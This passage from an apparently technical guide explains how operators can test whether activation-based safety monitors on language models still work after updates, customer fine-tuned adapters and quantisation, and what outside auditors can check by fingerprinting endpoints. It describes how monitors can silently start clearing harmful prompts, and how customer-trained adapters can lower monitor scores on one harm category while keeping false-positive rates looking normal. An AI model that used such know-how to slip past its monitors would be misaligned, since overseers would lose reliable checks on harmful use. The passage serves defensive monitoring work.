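After the downward shift, the probe sends about a third as many benign prompts to the second-stage language model, but it also clears more than twice as many harmful ones. A better second stage can't fix this, because the language model never receives the prompts that the probe clears.

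Spot checks of cleared traffic would not reveal the shift quickly either. With 1,000 harmful requests among a million benign ones, a random sample of 10,000 cleared requests would contain, on average, about 0.6 harmful ones before the shift and 1.4 after it. Scoring a few hundred stored harmful prompts with the monitor is a much more efficient test.

Very low alarm rates take so many prompts to measure that even benign ones run short. By the earlier formula for a recount, an operator would need about 32,000 fresh benign prompts to reliably detect a doubling from 0.05% to 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 0.05% for its whole system, so its first-stage probe may well have a looser threshold, which would take fewer prompts to check.

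### How many tests do customer adapters require?

If each customer has a separate adapter, each adapter produces a different set of activations. The number of combinations to test is

adapters × monitors × releases

With a new release every month, testing four monitors on each of 500 adapters would take 24,000 tests a year. At each release, one pass per adapter over the reference prompts supplies activations for all four monitors, so the tests would require 6,000 passes a year.

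Suppose each pass uses 300 harmful prompts and 1,600 benign ones, enough to detect a doubling of the false-positive rate from a 1% target with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The total is 11.4 million prompts, or about 3% of a year's traffic for a service that handles a million requests a day. At a 0.1% target, each pass needs 16,000 benign prompts, and the total rises to about 98 million, or 27% of yearly traffic. For prompt monitors, the model doesn't have to write replies to any of these. Testing everything therefore looks practical at a 1% target but may not be at 0.1%.

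Interpreting the results could take more work than computing them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 24,000 tests a year would produce about 1,200 false alarms even if no monitor degraded. Doubling the benign set to 3,200 prompts would allow a 1% chance per test, which would reduce the number of false alarms to about 240 a year. The operator could also use a second set of prompts to retest only the monitors that fail.

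Each adapter's reference set should include some benign prompts from the customer's field, where fine-tuning may shift scores the most. Each adapter can also have its own thresholds. For 500 adapters and four monitors, this means storing only 2,000 numbers.

#### When is it reasonable to test only some?

The merged and separate versions of an adapter are the best candidates for shared testing. In Duan's benchmark, 98% of the probes that had big drops in either version had them in both. An operator could test one version fully and spot-check the other. The same overlap between QLoRA and the LoRA versions was only about 74%, so results for one shouldn't substitute for results for the other.

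Duan also recommends spot checks for quantised models. These should include recounting flags, because the benchmark's reassuring results for quantisation don't cover false positives at a frozen threshold.

Random sampling can estimate how common failures are, but it can't show that any particular untested adapter would pass. If an operator tests 60 of 500 adapters and finds no failures, up to 22 of the other 440 could still fail, at 95% confidence. Testing the adapters with the highest predicted risk first finds more failures for the same effort, but it leaves those with low predicted risk untested. Either approach is reasonable if the operator trained the adapters with a common recipe, an undetected failure would do limited harm, and the untested adapters stay on a fallback.

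A monitor is much harder to defend when customers train their own adapters, because a customer may be the attacker. Shire and Kim trained 30 updates to lower the monitor's scores on one category of harm. In all 30, the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its value after an ordinary update. Testing a sample of other customers' adapters would reveal nothing about such an update, and an ordinary risk prediction might rank it as safe. The operator should test every customer-trained adapter with harmful prompts from each category, and could start with the adapters that handle the most traffic or the most dangerous subjects.

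### Has the traffic changed, or the model?

A rise in live alarms after a release could come from the new model or from a change in what users ask. Scoring the same stored prompts on both models isolates the model's effect. If the operator can still run the old model, it can score current traffic on both as well. Suppose this gives the following alarm rates:

| Prompts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
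| Stored benign prompts | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Earlier traffic | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Current traffic | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The live alarm rate has risen from 1.4% to 4.5%, a factor of 3.2. The change in traffic alone raises the rate by a factor of 1.8 on the old model. The update alone raises it by a factor of 1.5, both on earlier traffic and on the stored prompts. Multiplied together, these factors would give only 2.7, so the update must affect current traffic more than it affected earlier traffic. The operator should add some of the new traffic to the reference set, after someone has checked that it's benign, and look for the topics where scores have moved most.

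The traffic rows don't show how many alarms are correct, so someone has to label a sample to tell a surge in attacks from a new, harmless use of the service.

During a gradual rollout, the operator can instead randomly assign new conversations to the old or new model. Both models then receive the same kinds of opening prompts, so a difference in alarm rates beyond chance comes from the update. Later turns are less comparable because the prompt includes the model's earlier replies and the users' responses to them.

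Between releases, the operator can also score a hundred of the stored prompts every day. If nothing has changed, each score should match its stored value apart from small numerical differences between machines. A large mismatch on even a few prompts would suggest that someone had changed the weights, template or serving software without updating the record. This check needs far fewer prompts than recounting flags because it compares individual scores.

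### What can outsiders check?

A customer or auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies can't run these tests on activations, but can still look for signs that the model has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that does this for an endpoint, the address through which customers use a model.

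Stability Monitor sends a fixed set of prompts, each many times, for a total of 800 requests. It keeps only the first token of each reply and converts it to a vector. For each prompt, it then compares the earlier vectors X with the new ones Y, using the energy distance:

E = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

On the right, E‖·‖ is an average distance, and X′ and Y′ are second draws from the same samples as X and Y. The formula compares the average distance between the two samples with the average distances within each. For example, a model might have begun its replies with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise, and now begin with "Yes" only 60% of the time. If the distance between the two words is 1, the result is 0.84 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. If the model had not changed, the result would be zero apart from sampling noise.

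The system adds up these distances over all prompts. It then repeatedly shuffles the old and new replies to each prompt and counts how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the original. Because it repeats this comparison every few hours, it uses a statistical method designed for continuous checking and reports a change once the accumulated evidence passes a set level.

Leshin and colleagues tested the method on models they hosted themselves. It needed only one fingerprint after the change to detect a different model family, a new version, different serving software or 8-bit quantisation. It needed 18 to detect a reduction in sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are) from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms.

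The system also found large differences between companies serving the same model. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct triggered a change report, while the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. In another case, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

A detected change in replies is weak evidence that an activation monitor is affected. Changing the temperature alters the replies but not the activations on the user's prompt, so a monitor that reads only the prompt would give the same scores. Hardware changes can also be detected as changes in replies, although the one hardware test of a frozen probe found almost no effect on its false-positive rate. An update could also shift a probe's scores while hardly changing the first tokens of replies to the prompts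 used to detect changes.

Fingerprinting can't reveal the monitor's threshold, its error rates or even whether it is running. Sending harmful prompts wouldn't fully reveal these either, because an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or the monitor blocked the request. A report that the model has changed still gives a customer reason to ask what changed and whether the provider has retested its monitors. To check the answer, an auditor would need the provider's test records or supervised access to the activations.
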